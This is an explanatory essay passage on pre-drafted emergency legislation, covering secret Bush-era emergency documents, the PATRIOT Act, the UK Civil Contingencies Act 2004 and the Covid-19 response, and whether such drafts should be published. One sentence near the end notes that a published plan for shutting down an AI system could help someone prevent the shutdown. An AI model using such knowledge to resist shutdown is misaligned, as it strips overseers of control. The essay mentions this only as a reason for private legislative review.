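The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) analyses records of the Bush administration's reviews from 2004 to 2008. The records show that government lawyers were revising one document in June 2008 because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center infers from the timing that the opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which upheld the right of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention. Officials evidently try to keep the drafts consistent with the law, but the public can't tell whether they succeed. A president's signature could not make an unconstitutional order lawful, but officials might detain people under it before a court ruled.

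Shelf drafts can also give officials a second chance to obtain powers that legislators have refused them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance and search powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some critics took its length and quick passage as a sign that officials had been waiting for an opportunity. Officials had sought some of these powers before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law.

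That history is consistent with good faith. Officials who believed in 1996 that they needed a power would naturally ask for it again after a much worse attack, and lawmakers already knew the arguments. Congress also set many of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. But some powers applied well beyond terrorism. One section let investigators of any federal crime search a property and tell the owner later. In fiscal year 2013, courts recorded 11,129 requests for such warrants or extensions, and only 51 concerned terrorism.

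Supporters of advance drafting reply that the alternative is to write the same law during the crisis, with even less scrutiny. New Zealand's Law Commission took this view in the early 1990s and recommended that legislators design emergency powers in advance for each kind of emergency. Moosavian and colleagues cite the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a law that benefited from being drafted in a calm period. A special parliamentary committee examined the draft during a long consultation. Under the finished Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

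The government could have used the 2004 Act against Covid-19 but chose not to. Officials advised that the Act was for emergencies too urgent for ordinary legislation, and that ministers still had time to pass a bill. Moosavian and colleagues dispute this reading because nothing in the Act excludes an emergency that the government can see coming. The official advice also listed "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny" among the practical and political considerations. Having a draft bill ready made it easier for ministers to avoid the 2004 Act, which had stronger safeguards. They justified the bill partly by saying it would let Parliament debate the powers first, but then imposed the lockdown through regulations that Parliament had not debated.

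People have time to examine a draft law before a crisis, but only if it is published. The British government did not publish its influenza bill before the pandemic, and even the report on Exercise Cygnus was "not originally intended for publication", according to the UK government's *Annex A*. If outsiders had read the bill in 2018, someone might have asked what would happen if the government wanted to stop a disease from spreading. Critics have already been able to examine the AI bills before Congress, which could serve as shelf drafts if they fail to pass.

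Publishing such drafts is risky in some fields. A public plan to rescue banks might start the run it was meant to stop, and a detailed plan for shutting down an AI system could help someone prevent the shutdown. A legislative committee could examine these drafts in private, as some members of Congress already review covert intelligence operations.

Legislators can also handle the immediate response separately from the longer-term law. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends reviewing whether the Civil Contingencies Act could serve as a temporary measure while Parliament considers a bill specific to the emergency. Ministers would have powers immediately, and the Act's 30-day limit on emergency regulations would force them to return to Parliament. However, ministers would have to be willing to use the Act, and in 2020 they avoided its safeguards.
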